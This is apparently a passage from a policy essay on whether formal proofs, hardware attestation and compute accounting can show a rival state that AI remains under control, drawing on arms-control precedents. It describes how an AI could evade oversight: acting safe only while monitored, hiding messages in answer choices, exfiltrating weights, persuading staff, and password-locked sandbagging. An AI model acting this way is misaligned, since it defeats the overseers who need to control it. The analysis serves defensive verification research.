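If permits expire at midnight and nobody else can issue them, the agents can't spend more than $50,000 a day in total, however many there are. The engineers don't have to analyse all the agents together, which would be infeasible because even 1,000 agents with two states each have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combined states.

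The method needs care when components depend on each other. If A is safe provided that B is, and B is safe provided that A is, both could be unsafe without contradicting either proof. Proofs can avoid this circularity by relying only on what happened at earlier steps. If each component is safe at every step provided that the other was safe at all earlier steps, and both start out safe, then by induction both stay safe.

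The remedy is only partial because the engineers have to write down every way the components affect each other. They may remember messages and payments but forget that the agents all trade in the same market or all advise the same official. The permits also don't restrain an agent that someone has connected to a different bank account.

### Why "no hidden aim" is not a fact about one run

A run is a complete record of what a system received and did on one occasion. The water tank's bound is a claim about each run separately, because in any run the level either passes 100 litres or doesn't. If the bound is false, one run is enough to show it.

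Hidden aims, by contrast, can be impossible to detect from a record of what an AI did. Suppose one AI helps its operators whether or not anyone is watching, and another helps them only while a monitor is working and would copy itself elsewhere if the monitor failed. If the monitor never fails, the two can behave identically, because they differ only in what they would have done if it had failed.

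Carey and Everitt draw a related distinction between two forms of obedience. The weaker form requires only that the AI meet every request its operators actually make. An AI that talks them out of ever making a request satisfies this, no matter how it would have responded. The full definition therefore depends on what would happen if someone intervened and made the request anyway.

An advantage of proof over observation is that it can cover circumstances that never arise. If a proof covers every possible run in a model of the system, it can show that no hidden aim could lead to a specified harm in that model. It still wouldn't show that the AI has no hidden aim. The valve program keeps the tank from overflowing whether the network's aim is to fill the tank or to flood the building, but the aim still matters if the network can also act outside the valve program, for example by emailing the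 plumber.

To prove that an AI lacks an aim, researchers would need a formal definition of having one. Carey and Everitt defined control by behaviour partly because people can test behaviour without access to an AI's internals. They expect that a direct definition of corrigibility would need a formal account of intent. Researchers have proposed such accounts, but a proof would also have to connect an account to the billions of numbers inside a large model. Faster proof tools wouldn't help until researchers had specified what to prove.

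### Listing every way to do harm

The engineers might avoid the question of aims and try to prove that a system harms nothing. In the online discussion of Dickson's essay, a reader objected that this requires knowing every way in which everything else can be harmed, whereas proving that a program resists attacks requires specifying what the program should do.

The reader's example was a program that sends ordinary-looking requests to a database on the internet and triggers an undiscovered bug. The specification would have to exclude that series of requests, but nobody could write the exclusion without already knowing about the bug. The developers could forbid the program to affect anything, but it would then be safe and useless. Software is still an easier case than the human body, because software's behaviour is at least written down.

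Gabbay (2026) notes in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that a proof certificate can't show that the policy it certifies is the right one, so a certificate doesn't help establish that proved properties add up to control.

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a specification only has to describe which states are acceptable in a particular setting, not human values or every possible harm. The system then has to do its job without leaving those states. For an electricity grid, they might be ranges of voltage and frequency. A list of permitted states is much shorter than a list of possible harms, and engineers already work this way.

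The answer is convincing for the grid itself. But the list of permitted states doesn't cover every effect, so somebody has to judge that the unlisted effects don't matter or that the system can't cause them. For example, an AI would meet the specification if it kept the voltage perfect while using the grid's control messages to attack the database.

Ammann also proposes a way to limit hidden messages. If several answers are equally acceptable, an AI can encode a message in its choice among them. With 1,024 acceptable answers, each choice can carry ten bits of information. Ammann suggests proving both that an answer is correct and that it is the only acceptable one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Over 1,000 such questions, the AI could still send 1,000 bits, but the operators would know the limit. Few practical questions have exactly one acceptable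 answer, but Ammann allows for a looser version that limits how much information the choice can carry.

This bears on whether guaranteed safe AI can address the gravest risks, which Dickson doubts. Ammann's proposed secure container would not change an AI's aims. It is meant for systems that might be able to manipulate people, copy themselves out of a laboratory or improve themselves, so the approach isn't limited to minor dangers. The container is not meant for systems that could discover and exploit new physics by computation alone, because these might escape in ways that no existing model includes.

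If the containment works, it addresses loss of control for the AI inside. Another reader in the same discussion objected that an AI outside could build its own infrastructure out of sight. So the disagreement depends more on how much of the world's powerful AI its owners would be willing to keep in containers than on logic. They are now connecting it to email, company files and the open internet.

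### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some theorists go further than Dickson and argue that control is mathematically impossible to prove. Most of their arguments build on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for all programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or none do.

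In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this to harm. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I and then harms people. The new program does harm exactly when T stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program will do harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

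The proof is correct, but it only rules out a checker that is right about every program. A particular program can still have a proof. In the tank example, the network could be any program, including one built by the recipe above. If the valve stays shut until a request arrives, the level in the model never passes 100 litres, even if the network never finishes computing.

Alfonseca and colleagues know that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence can't be restricted like this, because it must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. This argument is about usefulness, and it is more serious than the theorem. The most useful AI may be the hardest to prove anything about. But a system could run any computation internally and still be limited in what it can do to the world.

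Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not, in general, make it impossible to decide whether a machine has a trait such as being contained. This is plausible, since the theorem covers only what a program computes, and whether a machine is contained also depends on what it is connected to.

Melo and colleagues accept that no checker can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. Their intuitive explanation is that an AI could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. But they also show how to build an unlimited number of AI systems with proven properties, by starting with components that provably have a property and combining them in ways that provably preserve it. One design passes every output through a judging program and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. The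 result provably satisfies the judge if both the AI and the judge always finish running. The remaining difficulty is writing a judge that correctly defines acceptable output, which is the specification problem again.

Retraining seems to bring the impossibility back. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) agrees that exhaustive search could in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may be as hopeless as checking every position in chess. But the paper proves that no program can decide in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself. It concludes that a system can have a lasting safety certificate only if it has stopped changing what it computes.

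That conclusion is too strong. The theorem assumes that the rule for making modifications turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. If engineers accept a modification only with a proof that it preserves the property, their rule never does this and the theorem doesn't apply. They could retrain the tank's network every night and the bound would still hold, as long as they left the valve program alone. Gumbau Mezquita would fairly count this as giving up some generality, but a worried government might think that worthwhile.

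A newer result uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated a string of symbols is by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let K(x) be the complexity of x, a record of one input, the AI's output and the policy it should follow, and let P(x) mean that the output complies. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for any sound proof system there is a threshold beyond which it can't prove

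P(x) and K(x) > n

for any x. The argument is short. If such proofs existed for arbitrarily large n, a program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the x in it. That program only needs to contain the proof system and the number n, so its length grows roughly with the number of digits in n. For large n it is shorter than n, which contradicts the proof that no program that short prints x.

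Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity. But the obstacle in the theorem is proving that a behaviour is complicated, which isn't needed to show that it complies. Suppose the policy is that a car's speed stays at or below 100. Even if the record contains a billion unpredictable digits from the car's cameras, a checker only has to compare the output speed, say 60, with 100. The theorem doesn't rule out Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof to each individual action.

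In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider combines several of these results into a case against "complete control", which means predicting everything an AI will do and ensuring that it is safe in all possible situations. Nobody is likely to achieve that, but people control many things they can't fully predict, as the tank shows.

The theorems do mean that a verifier state can't build a checker that will always give an answer, whatever AI the prover state has. It would have to persuade the prover state to design its systems so that their important properties can be proved, and the prover state may already have built its most powerful systems without doing so.

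## Why should a rival believe that the proof covers the AI it is worried about?

Imagine that the prover state does design its systems so that engineers can prove things about them, and sends its rival a proof certificate. Depending on what other evidence comes with it, the certificate could help to support any of five claims, each harder to establish than the one above it:

1. This code, or this set of weights, has property P in world model M.
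2. The system running in this building is the one in the proof.
3. Every system of this kind that we have declared has P.
4. We have no undeclared systems of this kind.
5. No AI that we run can escape our control.

Weights are a trained model's adjustable values, and a declared system is one that the state has disclosed under an agreement.

One example of a narrow property is a limit on how much data can leave a data centre. All outgoing data passes through a small program called a gateway, which stops sending once it has sent one gigabyte that day. An AI model whose weights fill a terabyte would need about 1,000 days to copy itself out through the gateway, so its operators would have time to notice.

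### "This program has the property"

The rival can check this claim on its own computers. It needs the gateway's code, the specification, the world model and the certificate, and it has to trust only its own engineers, machines and checker. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this is unusual. To believe a web page, a reader has to trust the website's software, the computers it runs on and the chips inside them. Some cryptographic proofs need no such trust, because the recipient can check them without knowing anything about the machine that produced them. The same is true of an ordinary mathematical proof.

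The rival has to see the code, because the theorem is about that code. The prover state could probably publish a gateway of a few hundred lines without much harm. It would be far less willing to hand over the weights of its best model, so the rival may be unable to check a proof about the model.

### "The machine in this building is running it"

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson, who asks how anyone would know that "the machine described by the proof is this machine". The wiring might differ from the design, or someone might have built in a secret way round the gateway. Dickson concludes that proofs about real machines would have to come with intensive, continuous inspection.

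Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular system. One way to do this is remote attestation, which works roughly as follows:

- A hash function turns the gateway's code into a short string, its fingerprint. Changing a single character of the code changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can find a second program that has the same one.
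- The verifier state computes the fingerprint of the code in the proof.
- The verifier state sends a fresh random number to the chip in the data centre. The chip computes the fingerprint of the code it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key stored inside it.
- The verifier state checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. The random number prevents the prover state from sending an old answer again.

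If the fingerprints match and nobody else has the key, the chip has loaded the proved code. Anyone who extracts the key can use any machine to sign any fingerprint.

Ammann suggests using hardware called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it as a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Ammann concedes that to be really confident, people would also need to know nobody had tampered with the hardware.

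This is a large concession if the hardware belongs to a great power. Harack and colleagues warn that for such states, unrestricted physical access "undermines all potential hardware governance". They mean that nobody can safely assume the protections would hold against a great power, not that it could break all of them. They also note that NVIDIA did not design the security features of its Hopper chips, widely used for AI, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

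A rival can't answer this question by looking inside the chips either. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to map them without destroying the chip. There is no known way to prove two chips are identical, so taking one apart doesn't show that another is safe.

They therefore propose restricting physical access. Inspectors from both sides would watch the installation, and cameras and other sensors would then monitor the building. Tamper-evident seals would show whether anyone had opened the equipment. Key components would answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so that nobody could take one away and modify it unnoticed. AI chips often break down, so a missing answer would not prove cheating. Inspectors would need to compare it with other records, such as power use.

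The checking devices can also sit outside the AI chips. They don't have to be fast, so engineers could build them from older, simpler components that both sides can examine. This answers part of Dickson's objection, because inspectors wouldn't have to compare every transistor in the data centre with a design. They could examine a simple gateway and leave the AI chips behind it unexamined, as long as no data could leave by another route. Dickson is still right that the proof can't replace inspectors, because they would have to rule out every other route, and transmitters are getting smaller and easier to hide.

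Inspectors can also combine protections. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another, so the chance of getting past both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. But if both mechanisms rely on the same secret key, someone who steals it may defeat both.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the AI chips, two use separate devices that monitor network traffic or physical signs such as power use, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

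*Certificates for single actions.* Gabbay proposes that an AI agent attach a cryptographic certificate to each action, which the recipient can check without trusting the agent or repeating its computation. The policy first has to become an equation. Suppose a message of size s must go to an approved address d₀, and the day's running total must rise from c to c + s. If the agent reports a destination d and a new total c′, it follows the policy exactly when

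(d − d₀)² + (c′ − c − s)² = 0

Neither square can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both conditions hold. The certificate is a short cryptographic proof that the equation holds.

The operator of a neighbouring network could refuse any message without a certificate, whichever machine sent it. This avoids Dickson's question as long as somebody can refuse the message, but it doesn't help if data leaves through an unmonitored cable.

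Attestation and Gabbay's certificates are only as secure as the cryptography they use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods used on the internet. According to the statement, the public faces no immediate danger, and the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics.

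Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish their methods or name the algorithms affected by the encryption flaws they say their models found. US agencies had alluded to the findings three days earlier but described them differently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice it issued alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

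The findings do not affect ordinary proof certificates, because checking one requires no cryptography. They might affect attestation, depending on which algorithm a chip uses to sign its answers, and the public can't yet tell which algorithms other than the post-quantum standards are safe. If one of the weaknesses allowed forged signatures, a state that knew how to exploit it could make any machine appear to be running the proved gateway. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, so a Chinese inspector would have reason to distrust an American attestation that relied on older algorithms.

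In principle, designers can guard against quantum attacks by replacing current algorithms with post-quantum ones. Harack and colleagues already expected this change and thought that the extra computation would be minor compared with what the AI systems use. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. Chips could take longer, because an owner can't update a signing method built permanently into the hardware.

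### When a certificate lapses

A correct theorem stays true, but it can stop applying to the system in use. Let f(s, x) be a model's reply to a message x, where s is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before each conversation. Suppose researchers prove that f(s₀, x) is acceptable for every x. If the operator then changes the prompt to s₁, the model's weights and their fingerprint stay the same, but the theorem doesn't cover f(s₁, x). The fingerprint therefore has to include the prompt and everything else that the theorem depends on.

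Different changes undermine different proofs:

| Change | Proof about the model's replies | Proof that the gateway limits outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | Lapses | Still applies |
| An operator changes the system prompt | Lapses unless it covers all prompts | Still applies |
| An operator adds a tool with its own internet connection | Lapses if the tool produces inputs that the proof doesn't cover | Lapses |
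| An electrician connects a second cable | Still applies | Lapses |

Like the water tank proof, the proof about the gateway survives retraining because it holds whatever the model does. But it relies on a world model in which all data leaves through the gateway. A new tool or cable can make that world model false without any change to the gateway's code, so attestation of the gateway would not detect the problem. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their method alone can't verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because a model could use those tools to move data in and out.

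The two governments could set up the chips to run only software whose fingerprint was on an agreed list. This would make unannounced changes much harder, but the prover state would need its rival's permission for every urgent repair, and the rival could refuse in a crisis. Harack and colleagues describe an alternative in which the prover state issues the permissions itself and the rival sees each one. The rival would then know when a certificate had lapsed but couldn't stop the new version from running.

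### "All our declared systems have the property"

A country may have thousands of gateways, and the verifier state needs a certificate and an attestation for each, or a way to check a sample. To allow sampling, the prover state first publishes a fingerprint of each gateway's records. The verifier state then picks gateways at random and asks to see their original records. If the prover state altered those records after learning which ones it had to show, they would no longer match the fingerprints.

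Suppose the prover state has tampered with 100 of 10,000 gateways, and the records would reveal the tampering. A random sample of 300 gateways has about a 95% chance of including at least one that was tampered with. If the state tampered with only one gateway, the chance is 3%. Sampling is good at detecting widespread cheating, but it would probably miss a single tampered gateway, which is enough for a model to escape.

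The governments also have to agree on which systems the declaration covers. They might choose models whose training took more than a certain number of operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer. As Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors can establish that a model falls below such a limit without knowing whether the limit addresses the danger. If the governments classify models by their abilities instead, a developer could hide a model's abilities by making it perform badly unless the user types a password, as Harack and colleagues describe. Inspectors who only ran tests could easily mistake the model for a weak one, whereas a proof that covered every input would also cover the password.

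Scher and Thiergart add that for many purposes, inspectors would need to know about every running copy of a model. Searching for the model's fingerprint isn't enough to find them all, because changing one weight among billions gives a copy a new fingerprint. This also makes a list of forbidden fingerprints easy to evade. It is much safer to list the permitted ones, which also excludes models that inspectors have never seen. Scher and Thiergart think a promising approach is to use strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and to monitor that data centre closely.

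### "We have no undeclared systems"

A government can prove that it has an AI with a certain ability by demonstrating that ability, but to prove that it has no such AI, it would have to account for every place where one could be running. Harack and colleagues describe three ways to reduce this difficulty: states make declarations specific enough to check, other states look for omissions, and inspectors account for a resource in limited supply, which for AI is computing power.

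This last approach is called compute accounting. Let T be the number of chip-hours available to a country in some period, D the number whose use inspectors have confirmed, and V the smallest number that a forbidden activity requires. If

T − D < V

there isn't enough computing power left for the activity.

Suppose a country has a million AI chips. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, its total computing T is 2.16 billion chip-hours. If training a forbidden model takes 10,000 chips for all 90 days, the computing needed for a violation, V, is 21.6 million chip-hours. That is 1% of T, so inspectors have to account for more than 99% of the country's computing. Harack and colleagues ask how concerned a state should be if a perfect verification system covers only 80% of the other side's hardware, and answer that it depends on the agreement's purpose. In this example, the uncovered 20% could train 20 forbidden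 models.

Inspectors can be wrong about all three numbers:

- T is too low if the country has hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and can be small if many of them train a model together. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, but that doesn't account for chips that have already gone missing.
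- D is too high if the country exaggerates its harmless work. It might declare that a job took 100 hours when it took 80, and use the other 20 in secret. Inspectors could repeat some jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and use power meters to check the total. But the country could also write deliberately wasteful code, and researchers are still working on ways to detect tricks of this kind.
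- V falls as training methods improve. If it halves, inspectors have to account for more than 99.5% of the computing instead of 99%.

Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. If a copy needs 16 chips, it uses 0.0016% of the total in this example, far too little for compute accounting to detect. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A system like the one they propose might give good evidence that a country isn't secretly training a large model, but not that the country has no hidden copy of a model it has already trained.

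Whistleblower programmes and interviews could fill some of the gap. They need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them closer to ready than the technical layers. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Fewer people will know about a secret site if AI systems do most of the work there.

Whistleblowers are little help if nobody knows that the system exists. An AI that has copied itself onto other computers is an undeclared system, and its own government may not have discovered it. Compute accounting doesn't depend on what officials know, so a careful audit might find the stolen chip-hours, but only if the copy used enough of them.

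### What the evidence gives away

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, because the evidence that reassures a rival may also help it to attack. The location of chips is one example. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a signal within one millisecond, round trip, is at most 150 kilometres away. Inspectors could use this to confirm that chips are where the government has declared them, but armed forces that depend on those chips would not want an enemy to know where they are.

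The theorem can also reveal secrets. If an AI controls an air-defence system, its specification might state when it is allowed to fire, and its world model might include the range of its radar and the speed of its missiles. The bridging assumptions may reveal even more. The developers of seL4 publish theirs so that users know what to check, but if a state disclosed everything that must hold for a weapon to work safely, an enemy could learn what to attack.

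The verifier state also needs to keep its tests secret, because a prover state that knew them could build a model that passes them and misbehaves elsewhere. Harack and colleagues propose running the tests in a neutral data centre that both states inspect. The prover state first publishes fingerprints of its code and data, and later sends the originals to the data centre in encrypted form. The computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints, run the verifier's tests, release only the results and delete everything else. The main technical obstacle is security, for which they know of no robust public solution.

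Even yes-or-no results reveal information. Twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a rival that chose its tests well could learn a great deal about how the other side builds its AI. The prover state could refuse a test that would reveal too much, but the rival might see the refusal as an admission of guilt.

Zero-knowledge proofs could hide the code, but Harack and colleagues consider them impractical at scale because they need so much computing power. Such proofs also can't hide the specification from the verifier state, which has to know what the proof establishes.

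### "No AI that we run can escape our control"

To support this claim, a government would need a definition of control that its rival accepts and, for every kind of AI in the country, all the evidence described so far. The rival would have to trust the inspectors, the hardware and the chip count. It would also have to trust every operator not to add a tool or a cable that makes a certificate lapse.

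Even if every gateway worked and no system were hidden, the gateways would not be enough to show that the AI was under control. The rival would know only that no model could send out more than a gigabyte a day through a gateway, and a gigabyte can hold more than 100 million words, enough for a model to give instructions to an accomplice. A model could also persuade an engineer to carry its weights out of the building on a disk. And if a model had escaped a month earlier, the government could truthfully say that it no longer ran that model.

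"No AI that we run" also includes AI in weapons. Harack and colleagues expect that after five years of serious effort, states could verify rules about computing in data centres but would still have only limited means of verifying rules about AI-enabled weapons. These weapons move around, and armies are reluctant to let foreigners examine them. A government could send its rival a flawless certificate for a drone's software, but the rival would have little reason to believe that the drone was running that software unless the army let inspectors near it.

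## When has a narrow, checkable fact been enough to reassure a rival?

A rival that can't establish that all of a country's AI is under control might settle for checking something narrower. Arms control has often worked this way. Governments feared a nuclear attack or a secret bomb, so their inspectors checked what they could, such as the number of missile silos and the amount of nuclear material. Perhaps a theorem about a small program could likewise substitute for checking that all of a country's AI is under control.

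### Silos, kilograms and missiles

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements. Each side feared the other's warheads, but the agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers, because satellites could photograph a silo but couldn't count the warheads on the missile inside. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement froze the number of silos at what each side already had, 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. It also allowed up to 710 American and 950 Soviet launch tubes on submarines, if each side scrapped older launchers as it added tubes.

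The SALT I negotiators wanted a way to verify compliance that didn't require access to the other side's territory, according to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Each government would use its own satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide what they were meant to detect.

The treaty, whose text NTI reproduces, also let both sides modernise their missiles. The United States eventually put missiles with three warheads each in 550 of its silos. If each replaced a single-warhead missile, the change added 1,100 warheads. A satellite would still have counted 1,054 silos, so the count became a worse measure of the threat even though it stayed accurate.

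The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, tracks nuclear material using a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

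Inspectors also have deadlines, which roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives both figures:

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detecting a sudden diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
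| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The deadline is too late for metal, because a state could finish the parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to notice the loss, although it would still have to assemble the weapon. The agency's 2022 glossary says that absolute assurance is impossible and that the agency aims for "credible assurances".

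The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In a speech that appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan who had led the American negotiators, said verification was "effective" if it could detect any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. He conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections at any place and time, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors such access on American soil.

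Nitze argued that a hidden missile would be of little use because the Soviet Union couldn't test it, train troops to fire it or maintain a base for it without being noticed. He told the Senate that without flight tests the Soviets would come to doubt that the missiles worked, according to the news report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, similarly said the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

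Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors watched the factory at Votkinsk that had made the SS-20, the missile that worried Europe most. The treaty allowed inspections for 13 years because experts thought any remaining missiles would be nearly obsolete by then, according to ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history by American diplomats.

Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, counts 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union had eliminated by May 1991. They could have carried 3,154 warheads, while the United States gave up 856. The inspections missed 72 SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The United States learned of them only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. The 72 missiles equaled about 4% of the Soviet missiles destroyed, and an omission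 of that size could be acceptable under Nitze's standard. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker made the standard stricter by adding that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no test of compliance comparable to counting missile silos or weighing plutonium. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a stock is a violation depends on its purpose. A laboratory can use the same equipment to grow a dangerous germ for a vaccine test or for a bomb. Even a small stock is little reassurance, because a culture that doubles every hour could, with enough nutrients, grow from a gram to a tonne in about 20 hours.

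The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol. The Soviet Union joined the convention but ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Governments later negotiated over a protocol for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### What made the stand-ins work

These cases suggest four conditions for a useful stand-in:

- The threat can't exist without it.
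- It is hard to replace with something else.
- The other side can check it.
- A breach shows early enough for the other side to respond.

Nuclear material comes closest to meeting all four. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without it. The IAEA's significant quantities were the same in 2022 as in 2001 because the physics of a chain reaction had not changed. Missile silos were easy to see and slow to build, but extra warheads on each missile could partly replace extra silos. Biological weapons also require germs, but inspectors can't tell a forbidden stock from a permitted one, and a state can replace what it destroys within days.

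A ban also tends to be easier to check than a limit. Nitze expected START, the next treaty, to need more monitoring than INF because it would limit missiles instead of abolishing them. Under a ban, an inspector who finds a single missile has found a violation, but checking a limit of 1,000 requires counting them all.

Even a measurable number may mislead inspectors. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the earthquake waves they produced. The rock under the Soviet test site carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the analysts had to subtract a correction. Hafemeister, who was then working on the question at the State Department, writes that the correction used in 1987 was much too small.

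In hard rock, a tenfold larger explosion raises the seismic magnitude by roughly 0.75. If the correction for the test site's geology is too small by 0.2, a test looks 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, times as large as it was, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 277. American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, and Reagan sided with the accusers. In 1988 American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet site directly, and two years later the United States withdrew the charge. The instruments had recorded the waves correctly, but the model used to convert them into kilotons was wrong. The world model used in a proof about an AI can be wrong in the same way.

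### Three candidates for AI

An AI stand-in would be a property that a system has to violate before people lose control of it. Here are three candidates, judged by the same conditions:

| Proved property | Must loss of control break it? | Hard to get round? | Can a rival check it? | Does a breach show in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of a network's decisions | No | No | Yes, if it has the network | No |
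| A limit on what a system can do | For some routes | Only with inspections | The code, yes; the building, with difficulty | Only with constant monitoring |
| A cap on computing without a person's key | Yes, if the AI is to keep running | Partly | Not yet | For large training runs, probably |

A robustness proof shows that an AI's decisions never change when its input changes slightly. Such an AI could still copy itself to another country, because loss of control needn't involve a robustness failure. The proof is useful to the AI's owner but does little to reassure a rival, who could check it every day and never receive a warning. Such a proof could matter more for a network that monitors another AI, but even there it covers only small changes to the input.

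*A limit on actions.* The data-centre gateway does better. At its limit of one gigabyte a day, a large model with a terabyte of weights would need 1,000 days to copy itself out, which is far more warning than the IAEA gets for plutonium. But a second cable carrying ten gigabits a second can move those weights in about 13 minutes. Monthly inspections can't catch that in time, so the building would need sensors that cut the connection automatically. The limit also covers only one route to losing control, because an AI that persuades officials to obey it doesn't have to send its weights anywhere.

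The gateway resembles the inspection post at Votkinsk, where Americans watched what left the factory. Nitze could tolerate a few missiles getting past because they would be hard to use. That reasoning doesn't apply to software. An escaped AI needs no launch crew or visible base, and its new owner can test it on a computer without anyone outside noticing. It can also copy itself, so a single undetected escape may matter far more than a single hidden missile.

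*A cap on computing.* Suppose every AI chip has a counter. Let c be the number of operations it has performed and L the number it has permission to perform. The chip runs a batch of b operations only if

c + b ≤ L

and L rises only when the chip receives a message signed with a key that a person holds. If c starts at or below L, then c ≤ L is an invariant, whatever program the chip runs. If officials grant permission for one day at a time, the chip stops within a day of their last signature.

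This is the best of the three candidates because, to keep running against people's wishes, an AI would have to break the cap, obtain a signature or find chips without counters. It could still do irreversible damage in the day it had left. A lasting loss of control therefore meets the condition that the threat can't exist without the stand-in, but not every catastrophe does.

Computing power also has some of the advantages of nuclear material. Harack and colleagues point out that developing and running AI requires computing hardware, and that specialised chips greatly outperform other kinds. Chips are physical objects, so a government can control them more easily than data or algorithms. But better algorithms can partly make up for having fewer chips.

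Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If the significant quantity of plutonium had fallen at that rate since 2001, it would have gone from 8 kilograms to less than a millionth of a gram by 2022. Governments that agreed to cap computing would have to keep agreeing on lower caps.

Checking the counter is harder than proving the invariant. The rival would need the same evidence about hardware and undeclared systems as it would for the gateway. It would also have to consider who held the key, because a tired official might sign every request, or the AI might persuade the official to sign.

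Sharing locks of this kind has an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Both countries gained from avoiding accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A counter and a key might be equally easy to share. But the United States benefited from any lock on a Soviet weapon, even if it couldn't find out how many there were, whereas a state that limited its own AI in return for a rival's cap would want to know that the cap was in place.

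### How much warning would a rival get?

Suppose a state inspects every I months, takes D months to interpret what it finds and needs R months to respond. If a violation begins just after an inspection and becomes dangerous W months later, the state can respond in time only if

I + D + R < W

For plutonium, W depends on chemistry and engineering that change slowly. For AI, it depends partly on how fast the systems improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and count a model as able to do it if it succeeds half the time. Over a year, the length grows by a factor of

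2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

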